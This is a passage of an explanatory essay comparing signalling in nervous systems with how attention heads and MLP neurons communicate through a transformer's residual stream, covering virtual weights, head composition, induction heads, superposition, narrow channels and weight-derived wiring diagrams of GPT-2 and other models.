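Randi and colleagues also searched for pairs that responded reliably in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants. They found 53, equal to about 4% of the 1,310 responsive pairs. This is probably an underestimate, because a pair that communicates by both synapse and peptide would still respond in the mutants. Some signals that depended on dense-core vesicles took less than a second. Peptides can therefore carry the kind of fast signals that neuroscientists usually attribute to synapses, as well as set the background conditions.

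How far this applies to other animals is uncertain. Peptides travel only a short distance in a worm, and Randi and colleagues note that larger brains may limit the speed and reach of such signals. The worms were also held still, and the engineered strain moves at 0.03 millimetres a second or less, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Still, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in an unstimulated worm better than the synapse counts or the simulation.

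Researchers can also use wiring to find influences they had not suspected. The review *Connectomes* (2026) describes a study that charted inputs to the 1,314 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. The chart suggested that a group of eight neurons affects the fly's escape circuit, an influence that no earlier experiment had indicated. When researchers activated these neurons, the main escape neurons became more excitable.

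### What passes between areas of the cortex

In the mammalian cortex, signals between distant areas travel along axons and cross synapses, so they literally follow the wiring. But many axons may run from one area to another, and a list of them doesn't show which aspects of the first area's activity affect the second.

João Semedo and colleagues (2019) studied this question in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, and V2, which receives much of its input from V1. They recorded from groups of neurons in both areas at once and asked how well fluctuations in V1 could predict fluctuations in V2. Their method was reduced-rank regression, which Wu and Pillow (2026), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, describe as a way to find a low-dimensional linear mapping from many inputs to many outputs. In this case, the prediction has the form

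predicted V2 activity = V1 activity × B

where B is a table of weights with a row for each V1 neuron and a column for each V2 neuron. With 37 neurons on each side, B has 1,369 entries. In ordinary regression they can all take whatever values fit best. Reduced-rank regression limits how much can pass from one side to the other. At rank 1, the 37 V1 activities are first combined into a single weighted sum, and each V2 neuron's predicted activity is a fixed multiple of that sum. At rank 2 there are two such sums, and so on.

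*Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* (2024) describes a way to find the best table of a given rank m. Researchers first fit an ordinary regression, then keep only the m patterns that account for the most variation in the receiving area's predicted activity. They repeat this for different values of m and look for the point at which raising m no longer improves predictions on data not used in the fit.

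Semedo and colleagues needed only a few dimensions to reach that point. V2's fluctuations were related to a small set of activity patterns in V1, which they called a communication subspace. These were not the patterns in which V1 itself varied most. To test whether V1's activity was simply easy to summarise, they also predicted one group of V1 neurons from another, and those predictions drew on a wider range of patterns. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* (2022) describes the same kind of comparison, with two samples of 37 neurons from V1 to match the 37 recorded in V2.

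Activity patterns outside the subspace are private to V1, meaning that they don't affect the prediction for V2. Suppose the weighted sum counts two V1 neurons equally. If one becomes more active and the other less active by the same amount, the sum doesn't change. V1 could in principle do some of its processing in patterns like this without affecting V2, even though both neurons may have axons that reach V2.

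However, the subspace is a statistical fit to activity, and nobody has traced it as a set of synapses. A fit to activity recorded at the same moment can't show whether V1 is influencing V2, V2 is influencing V1, or some third area is driving both. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) uses the same regression with no time delay and avoids the word "communication", calling the result an "additive interaction subspace". The number of dimensions also depends on the recording. Recording a few dozen neurons while an anaesthetised animal looks at striped patterns may not show everything the two areas can exchange.

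Mollon, Takahashi and Danilova (2022), in *What kind of network is the brain?*, ask whether the white matter, the bundles of long axons that link areas of the cortex, works as a neural net or as a communications network. A neural net's representations of the world are built into its pattern of nodes and connections, whereas in a communications network the same axons would carry different information from moment to moment. A telephone cable works in the second way, so nobody could learn the subject of a call by examining the cable. If white matter works as a communications network, even a perfect map of it would not show what the signals mean, and neuroscientists would also have to discover the format in which areas send them.

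Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people compare the speeds of two moving objects. *How does the human visual system compare the speeds of spatially separated objects?* (2020) reports similar precision at every separation tested, and also when the objects moved in opposite directions or at right angles. People did no worse when the signals from the two objects first arrived in different halves of the brain. If the brain made these comparisons with dedicated neurons, each wired to a particular pair of places in the visual field, one might expect less precision for objects farther apart. The brain would also need about 500,000 such neurons to cover every pair among a thousand places, even before allowing for different speeds and directions.

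The paper favours a communications network for signals between cortical regions, but accepts that early visual areas behave like a neural net and that the division between the two is artificially sharp. The evidence seems to support about that much. The experiments measured people's judgements and did not record from the white matter. They count against one kind of fixed wiring, in which every pair of places has its own comparator, but other fixed arrangements might perform equally well.

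### How close these mechanisms come to a shared channel

None of these mechanisms both adds signals exactly and gives every later component access to the sum, the two properties that make the residual stream a shared channel.

Neuromodulation in the crab comes closest to the residual stream in its reach, since MCN5 acts on most of the neurons in the ganglion. But the source of its peptide matters, as it wouldn't if the peptide entered a common pool. The peptide bath excited LP, while MCN5 inhibits it. Fahoum and Blitz suspect that the bath reproduced the effect of a different neuron that releases the same peptide. A modulator's effect can therefore depend on where it is released and what is released with it. A modulator can also change the electrical properties of the cell that receives it, as it did with LPG, whereas a transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a text.

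Diffusing peptides need no dedicated connection between sender and receiver, and several neurons can release the same one. Their contributions add up only roughly, because a peptide becomes more dilute as it spreads, and once all the receptors are occupied, more peptide has no further effect. A neuron also can't release a negative amount to cancel another's contribution, whereas a transformer component can write the opposite of what an earlier one wrote. A cell can detect a peptide only if it has the right receptor, so the worm has something more like dozens of overlapping channels than a single one.

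The communication subspace is the closest mathematical match to how components read from the residual stream, because the receiver responds to some directions in the sender's activity and ignores others. Transformer components read linearly by design, but in the cortex linearity is an assumption of the regression, which leaves part of V2's activity unexplained. The subspace also describes one pair of areas, and a third area could use V1's signals only if axons carried them there, directly or through other areas. White matter would have the same limit even if it does work as a communications network. Its axons could carry new information from one moment to the next, but only to the places where they end.

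## How attention heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream

Signals in the brain mix in ways that are hard to undo. A motor neuron, for example, turns all its inputs into one train of pulses, and nobody could work out from the pulses alone what each sender contributed. The residual stream also mixes signals, but only by addition. As Wang notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the stream at each token position is exactly the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have written there. (In GPT-2, the embedding includes a vector for the position as well as one for the token.) Researchers who record every component's output during a run can therefore calculate exactly what each one contributed to the stream.

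### A stream with two dimensions

GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, but two are enough to show how reading and writing work. Suppose the embedding is zero, writer A adds (2, 0) and writer B adds (0, 3). The stream then holds (2, 3).

A component reads the stream by multiplying it by its input weights. In the simplest case, these weights form a single read vector. The component multiplies each number in the stream by the matching number in the read vector and adds the results. Reader X has the read vector (1, 0), so it receives 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2. Reader Y has the read vector (1, 1), so it receives 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5.

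| Reader | Read vector | Share from A | Share from B | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Reading is linear, so reading the sum gives the same result as reading each contribution separately and adding the readings. If B wrote (0, −2) instead, Y would receive 0 and X would still receive 2. Y receives only the total, so it would also get 5 if A wrote (5, 0) and B wrote nothing. Researchers can see the breakdown by inspecting each output before the addition, but Y's computation has no access to it.

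The table gives the shares for one particular run. To describe the connection itself, one has to separate how active a writer is from the direction in which it writes. Suppose A and B are MLP neurons. A has output weights (1, 0) and an activity of 2, and B has output weights (0, 1) and an activity of 3. The virtual weight from a writer to a reader is the product of the writer's output weights and the reader's input weights:

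- A to X: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- B to X: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0
- A to Y: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1
- B to Y: 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

Multiplying each virtual weight by the writer's activity reproduces the shares in the table. B and X are attached to the same stream, but B has no direct effect on X because it writes in a direction that X does not read.

Between two MLP neurons, a virtual weight is a single number with a sign and a size, so it looks a lot like a synapse. A list of virtual weights could have the same columns as the table for the knee jerk. However, the model doesn't store these numbers. They follow from the output weights of one component and the input weights of another. A synapse between two neurons can strengthen on its own, but training can't change one virtual weight without also affecting others. If training turned B's output weights towards X's read vector, B's effect on every other reader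 would usually change too.

A virtual weight also covers only the direct linear effect. A might influence Y through a component between them that reads A's output and writes something new. How Y responds to its input of 5 depends on Y's nonlinear step.

### Why single numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning

The toy stream shows why rotating all the read and write vectors together doesn't change the model's behaviour. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, A writes (0, 2), B writes (−3, 0), X's read vector is (0, 1) and Y's is (−1, 1). The stream now holds (−3, 2) instead of (2, 3), but X still receives 2 and Y still receives 5.

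Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives no set of axes a special status. The rescaling step before each reading complicates this slightly. An MLP, however, applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's number separately, so rotating those numbers would change what the model computes. This gives researchers some reason to look for meaning in single MLP neurons and much less reason to look for it in single coordinates of the stream. Rotating the stream leaves virtual weights unchanged, so they are safer to study than the coordinates.

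### Three ways for one head to feed another

An attention head reads the stream three times, with separate input weights for its query, key and value. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In the table below, W_O is the earlier head's output weights, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the later head's query, key and value weights.

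| Type | Virtual weights | Where the earlier head wrote | What it changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_Q × W_O | The position the later head is working on | What the head matches keys against |
| K-composition | W_K × W_O | A position the later head could attend to | How well that position matches |
| V-composition | W_V × W_O | A position the later head attends to | What the head copies from there |

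In GPT-2 small, each head works with 64 numbers, so each product in the table is a 64-by-64 grid of virtual weights.

The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences includes both V- and Q-composition. The duplicate-token heads write a signal at the second "John", and the inhibition heads copy it to the final position, which is V-composition. There the signal enters the name movers' queries and steers them away from "John", which is Q-composition.

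V-composition is the simplest because it only chains two movements of information. If one head copies from the previous position and a later head does the same, the pair copies from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its copying matrix is the product of their copying matrices. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so it could have many more virtual heads than real ones, though it may not use them. In a small two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues fixed all the attention patterns and measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on paths through two heads in a row. The contribution was small, but they suspected it would be larger in bigger models.

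Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single combined head in this way, because they change where the later head attends.

### The induction head

The standard example of K-composition is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, "urs" is a good guess for the next token, even if the name never occurred in training. Two heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

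1. The first head always attends to the previous token. At the position of the first "urs", it reads "D" from one position back and writes a copy into the stream. The stream at "urs" now contains two things: the embedding of "urs", and the information that "D" came before it.
2. At the second "D", the later head, which is the induction head, computes its query from the embedding of "D".
3. At every earlier position, the induction head computes a key from what the first head wrote there. The key at "urs" therefore represents "D", and it matches the query.
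4. The induction head attends to "urs", reads the embedding of "urs" as its value, and writes a vector that raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

K-composition happens in step 3. Without the first head, the key at "urs" would represent only "urs" itself, and the second "D" would have nothing to match. One layer is not enough because "urs" and the second "D" start with no information in common.

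If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about ordinary language could not help. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. For the account to hold, an induction head must also match identical tokens and copy what it finds. Summary measures of these two behaviors, computed from the weights, showed that all the induction heads did both to an extreme degree.

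In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) identified which parts of the residual stream attention heads use to communicate in a small transformer. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs, using 32 tokens and 32 positions. Each input item came with a label, and the model had to supply the label for an item it had already seen. The model only ever used four subspaces of the stream. One held the embeddings, one held what the first head retrieved, and one held what the second head retrieved from the embeddings. The last was available for anything the second head retrieved from the first head's output.

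When the researchers expressed the weights in terms of these subspaces, each layer had one dominant pattern. The first head attended to the previous position, the second attended to positions where the first head had retrieved a matching token, and the output layer produced the token that the second head had retrieved.

The researchers then built a version in which each head's output gets its own section of a longer vector instead of being added to a shared one. They proved that, under idealised training conditions, only 19 numbers in this version can change during training. They found that three of these end up implementing the induction head, one for each step of its mechanism. When they let only those three change, the induction head formed just as before, perhaps slightly faster. So in a small enough model, one can identify the sender, the receiver and the part of the stream that links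 them about as precisely as a physiologist can for a reflex. But the longer vector gives every component that writes to the stream its own space, and real models don't have enough room for that.

### More writers than dimensions

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers, so 36,864 neurons share 768 dimensions. Its 144 attention heads write 64 numbers each, for a total of 9,216, or 12 times the number of dimensions. The ratio is higher in larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to one, as do the neurons above. They treat the dimensions as bandwidth, a limited capacity for passing on information. The token embeddings take up a fairly small part of it, leaving the rest for the heads and MLP layers.

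A residual stream with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so any further directions have to overlap with existing ones. In superposition, a model uses overlapping directions to store more features than the stream has dimensions. This can work if few features are active at once.

A two-dimensional stream can carry messages from three writers if only one writer is active at a time and each reader sets negative inputs to zero. For example, the writers can write in directions 120 degrees apart, each with a reader that reads along the same direction. If only the first writer is active, with a strength of 1, its own reader receives 1 and the other two readers receive −0.5 each, which they set to zero. But if all three writers are active at the same strength, their outputs add up to (0, 0) and every reader receives nothing.

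Leakage between directions shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. For two random directions, the average squared overlap is 1 divided by the number of dimensions, so the typical overlap in GPT-2 small is about 0.036, where 1 would mean identical directions. Many small overlaps can still add up, and they give almost every component that writes to the stream some virtual weight onto almost every later component that reads from it. Some of these are interference weights, which serve no useful purpose. Synaptic wiring mostly avoids this problem because most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them.

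### Writing persists until something cancels it

Whatever a component writes to the residual stream at a position stays in the sum for all the remaining layers unless a later component writes its negative, whereas a pulse in an axon lasts only milliseconds.

Suppose a new component C in the toy stream reads along (1, 0), receives 2, and writes (−2, 0). This changes the stream from (2, 3) to (0, 3). If X comes after C, it receives 0, even though A still wrote (2, 0) and the virtual weight from A to X is still 1. If X came before C, it would receive 2. The virtual weight depends only on A and X, but other components can cancel its effect.

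Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components of trained models delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect. Some heads attend mainly to the current position and write back a negative version of what they read there. They suggest that such components free up space for later ones, which they call memory management. They note that the components might instead delete information only under certain conditions, and they didn't test either idea by removing the components.

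A single write to the residual stream can remove information for every later component that reads the stream at that position. An inhibitory neuron can also oppose another neuron's effect, as interneurons in the knee-jerk reflex do, but it needs a synapse onto each cell it protects.

### Narrow channels between particular heads

Thousands of components share a few hundred dimensions, and pairs of them might use small subspaces to communicate. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such channels in GPT-2 small, an old model whose circuits researchers already knew well. They started with pairs of heads that earlier work on the Mary-and-John sentences had linked, and tried to find those links in the weights.

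Their starting point was the composition score, introduced by Elhage and colleagues, which measures how well a writer's output directions line up with a reader's input directions:

score = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix that maps the writer's input to its output, and R is the reader's matrix. The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the score was applied to whole heads, those known to interact did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen ones.

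Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces. Each piece reads along one direction and writes along one direction, and the pieces add up to the original matrix. Scoring the pieces separately made the links between heads visible. One piece of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's pieces for writing to a name mover. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Two pieces linked a duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads.

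To check that the model used these channels, they deleted one piece at a time and measured how much more the name mover attended to "Mary" than to "John". This difference would be 1 if all its attention went to "Mary". Deleting the highest-scoring piece from a single inhibition head usually reduced the difference by 7 to 14%, although it had almost no effect for one of the four heads. The reverse test, keeping only the highest-scoring piece of each inhibition head and deleting the other 63, gave stronger evidence. The average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four pieces out of 256 preserved nearly half the effect. When they kept each head's largest piece instead, the difference fell to 0.04.

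They also tested what the channel carries by replacing an inhibition head's output with a vector along that channel. They varied the vector's length and sign but did not base it on the sentence. Across 200 sentences, one sign made the name mover attend less to the first name and the other made it attend less to the second, whatever the names were. The channel thus represents a position in the sentence, and it needs only one dimension because there are only two names to choose between.

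Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned that intervening on a subspace can mislead, because it can change behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues responded by swapping the contents of the inhibition channel between sentences that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the right name, compared with −8% for the baseline that Makelov and colleagues reported. But it made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases, while a direction optimised specifically for the task did so in 45%. The channel is clearly important, but the model's answer also depends on other things.

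Narrow channels also have limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and asked it to name the missing object. The channels of three inhibition heads together span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it made the name mover attend to different items. With about nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. When the researchers set the channels to the region for the correct item, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three-item lists and to about 51% on eight-item lists, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-item lists. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the region, so the result shows that the channels control the model's choice, but not that the model could have chosen correctly unaided.

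The same method found no narrow channel for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. One plausible reason is that an induction head needs the identity of the previous token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and that won't fit into one or two dimensions. An inhibition head only has to distinguish a few positions. In the small model that Muşat and colleagues trained, the subspace corresponding to the K-composition channel had a dimension for every token and every position.

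These channels are private only in that few components use them much. Other heads can read the same direction, so Merullo and colleagues were able to find more members of the circuit by searching for heads that aligned with a known channel. They also found a similar channel between two heads in Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size. Their score doesn't apply directly to models with rotary position embeddings, which are now common, because these embeddings add a step between the query and the key.

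### A broadcast format for words

Many components read from some other directions in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Anthropic's Claude models for representations that the models could put into words, and found that many components respond to them. They compare these representations to the workspace that global workspace theory proposes in the brain. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

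Their tool, the Jacobian lens, extends the idea of a virtual weight. Multiplying a direction in the stream by the model's final matrix gives its direct effect on the score of every token, but leaves out everything that later layers do with it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how a small change in the stream at a given layer changes the final stream, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer, and read the stream h with

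token scores = W_U × J × h

where W_U is the final matrix. (The full version also rescales the result.) This assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and the researchers call the combinations that so few of them can form the J-space.

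Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream, with everything else unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

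A broadcast message should also work for several readers at once. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in questions about France's capital, language and continent, the same swap changed all three answers correctly. But in a larger test with 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The failures clustered where the original word had been only weakly active in the J-space, so the model may have represented those concepts in some other way.

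The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect them to affect its answers. Comparing them with other directions for the same concept gives better evidence. The researchers recorded the stream while the model prepared to talk about a concept, then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Yet when the model had to name an item it had been told to think of, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at the same strength.

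Some tasks bypass the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was active there. After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Translation and summarising also suffered badly, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were hardly affected. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but they admit that they can't predict which side a task will fall on.

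The researchers also found signs of broadcasting in the weights. In the middle layers, MLPs responded about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones. They responded to the output directions of single neurons about as weakly as to random ones. This test fed each direction to an MLP on its own, which never happens in normal use. The researchers then identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copied J-space content from one position to another. Switching these heads off changed the model's predicted next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But the share of trials in which the model could report a concept the researchers had inserted earlier in the text fell from 54% to 9%.

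The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, its readings make little sense in the first third of the layers, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

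In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the work a landmark in consciousness research but also list differences from the brain. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden all-or-none jump by which content enters the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by blending the embeddings of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the stream settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a capacity-limited system, but say it remains unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

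They also contrast the kinds of connection. In their theory, the brain's workspace depends on large neurons whose long axons reach across the cortex and determine where a message can go. The J-space has no cells or dimensions of its own. Its directions overlap with those that represent everything else in the residual stream, which every later component can access. Many components read from the J-space directions because training has aligned their input weights with those directions.

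## Wiring diagrams computed from a transformer's weights

A connectome leaves out how strong each synapse is, but anyone with a transformer has all of its weights and can calculate how well each component's output lines up with the input of each later one. Wang did this for seven language models and called the results communication maps, which cover the attention heads, MLP neurons, embeddings and final matrix. GPT-2 small has 633 million possible links, and scoring them all took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

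Most circuit researchers pick a task, such as the Mary-and-John sentences, and work back to the components responsible. A map made from weights doesn't require choosing a task, so it includes links for tasks that nobody has thought to study. But the work is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and the calculation doesn't show which links the model uses.

### The coupling coefficient

Wang scores each possible link with a coupling coefficient, which extends the composition score of Elhage and colleagues from heads to every kind of writer and reader:

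C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

As before, W is the writer's matrix and R is the reader's. Each pair of heads gets three scores, one each for the links into the later head's query, key and value. For two MLP neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction. It is 1 if the directions are the same or opposite, and 0 if they are at right angles.

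In the two-dimensional toy stream, writer A has output weights (1, 0), reader X has the read vector (1, 0) and reader Y has (1, 1). The virtual weight from A is 1 for both readers, but C is 1 for X and 0.71 for Y, because Y's read vector points partly in another direction. Doubling Y's read vector would double the virtual weight and leave C at 0.71, so C measures alignment but does not measure strength. It also omits sign. A map of C values therefore lacks the strength and sign columns of the knee-jerk table, although the weights contain both.

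Even unrelated components overlap a little, so C² should be compared with its chance level rather than with zero. C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, one for each pairing of a writer's direction with a reader's direction. For random directions, each squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream, so C² also averages 1/d, for both heads and neurons. This chance level is 1/2 in the toy stream, which is exactly the value of C² for A and Y, and 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

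C² is an average, so it can be small even for heads that share many directions. Suppose two heads each spread their weight evenly over the same 64 directions. Each direction of one head matches one direction of the other and is at right angles to the remaining 63, so C² is 1/64. That is 12 times the chance level, but C is only 0.125. If the heads share just one of their 64 directions, that match adds only 1/4,096 to C², which is less than the chance level, so a narrow channel between two heads can be too small to notice in C².

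### Choosing which links to draw

GPT-2 small has 28,512 candidate links between heads, three for each of its 9,504 ordered pairs of heads. Most are far from chance, and the table gives the share that fall at least two standard deviations above or below it.

| Where the link enters the later head | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

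In a model with random weights, only about 2% of pairs fall on each side. Wang calls the pairs below chance avoidant, because their directions are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. In Pythia-160m, training produced above-chance alignment within the first thousand steps and most of the avoidance later. Avoidance would reduce interference between two heads, but nobody knows why it occurs mostly in links to the value.

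Nearly half the candidate links are significantly above chance, and a diagram of just those would have more than 13,000 arrows. Wang therefore compares each link with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. He calculates each group's median score and a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort much. He then keeps the links that score far enough above their group's median, with a cut-off designed to limit false discoveries to 5%. This leaves 1,051 links, or 3.7% of the candidates.

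That figure is close to the 2.5% of possible links in the worm that are synapses, but the similarity means little because Wang's procedure partly builds in a sparse diagram. It assumes that most links in each group are background and selects the outliers. When he used the ordinary mean and standard deviation, which extreme values distort, 61% of the links dropped out. In Pythia-2.8B, a larger model, the original procedure keeps 7.6% of the candidates. Anatomists also have to decide what counts as a synapse, but a synapse doesn't disappear when stronger ones form nearby.

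The connections between individual MLP neurons look more like a conventional wiring diagram. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and most overlap about as much as random directions would. Chance alone should produce no pairs with C above 0.23, yet there are 78,861. Wang uses the term "wires" for the 2,066 pairs with C of at least 0.5, about one pair in 300,000. On ordinary text, the activity of wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, though this doesn't show that one neuron drives the other.

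### What the map of GPT-2 small contains

Most heads in the first two layers broadcast, meaning that many later heads are aligned with their output. Heads in the middle and late layers mostly receive. Links often span much of the model. About 13% of head pairs ten or eleven layers apart have at least one selected link, compared with 6.4% of pairs in adjacent layers.

Wang ran a standard clustering algorithm on the diagram, which sorted most of the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains the five heads that behave most like induction heads. In the diagram, a known previous-token head writes most strongly to the keys of all five. The induction mechanism requires this link, and Wang recovered it without giving the method any information about induction.

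This success may not extend to narrow channels, such as those from inhibition heads to name movers, which Merullo and colleagues could not reliably detect by scoring whole heads. The link to the induction heads may be broader, in which case an average over all directions would be well suited to detecting it.

To test whether the 30-head community does the copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. He measured the model's loss in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. The average loss fell from 12.61 nats in the first block to 0.21 in the repeat, because the model could copy. Wang then fixed each head in the community at its average output, so that it no longer responded to the input, and measured how much of this improvement disappeared.

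| Heads frozen | Number of heads | Improvement lost | Median for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The rest of the community | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The second row is the best evidence for the map. Copying depends heavily on those 25 heads, although they include none of the five that Wang had identified by their behaviour. They include the previous-token head. Freezing that head alone reduced copying by only 1.9%, and freezing the other 24 without it reduced copying by 13.5%, while freezing one of the random sets matched to those 24 reduced it by 36.1%. The heads seem to compensate for one another, so their importance shows only when several are frozen together. The first two rows add up to well over 100% for the same reason.

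The result was clearer in GPT-2 medium. Freezing its five main induction heads removed only 4.7% of the improvement, but freezing the 47-head community that contains them removed 93.4%. In larger models, the communities become too big to reveal much about individual links. The one in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. The test also failed in GPT-Neo, where freezing random heads, matched by layer, removed 97.1% of the improvement.

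Wang also searched for stream directions that many heads share. He took the ten most widely shared, picked the two most closely tied to a token's position rather than its identity, and deleted those two from the stream at every layer. GPT-2 small lost 92.3% of its copying improvement, compared with 0.2% when he deleted two random directions. However, its loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.6 nats. In the three Pythia models the rise was between 8 and 10 nats, which leaves a model with little ability to predict text, so it is unsurprising that it also loses the ability to copy.

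### Permitted channels and actual traffic

Wang describes the map as a graph of potential connectivity, which does not show what signals pass between components on a given input. Two components may be well aligned but never active on the same text. A later head may attend to a different position and never receive what the earlier one wrote. A component between them may write the negative of the signal, cancelling it before the later head reads it. The attention pattern changes with every input, so a fixed table of weights cannot include it.

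For this reason, researchers usually have to intervene on a running model to find out which channel it uses. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines query, key and value links from the weights, as Wang does, but selectively disables them to find out which ones a two-layer model relies on to choose the right name.

A connectome has a similar limit. In the fly, the touch neurons called JO-F have 78 synapses onto a grooming neuron that they barely excite. The two kinds of diagram differ more in what a missing link means. Without a synapse, one neuron can't directly influence another through the synaptic wiring, whereas a link missing from Wang's diagram only means that the alignment was unremarkable for its group. The writer can still affect the reader, and the effect can be substantial if the writer writes large enough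 numbers, because C leaves out size.

### A second measure gives a different diagram

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, drew their own wiring diagram of GPT-2 small's attention heads. They argue that a few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score, and they found that standard preprocessing of the weights changes the score substantially.

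Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores how heavily a head uses each direction. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the one that another head reads from, and gives a score from 0 to 64. If the subspaces have ten directions in common and are otherwise at right angles, the score is 10. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3. The two heads that shared all 64 directions evenly, with a C of only 0.125, would score 64. The drawback is that a direction a head barely uses counts as much as its main one.

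Over all pairs of heads, the rankings from the two measures agree well, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are −0.25 for query links, −0.11 for key links and 0.19 for value links. Selecting extreme pairs automatically lowers a correlation, so these numbers exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a diagram shows only the top few per cent of links, and those links differ depending on which measure is used.

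Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 highest-scoring links of each type. With the projection kernel, the diagram includes links that earlier research had found, from an inhibition head to name movers and from previous-token heads to induction heads. With the composition score, it contains more early heads with no known role and more links between distant layers. Some of the long-range communication in Wang's map could therefore result from the choice of score, though he compares links only with others that span the same distance, which should reduce any such bias.

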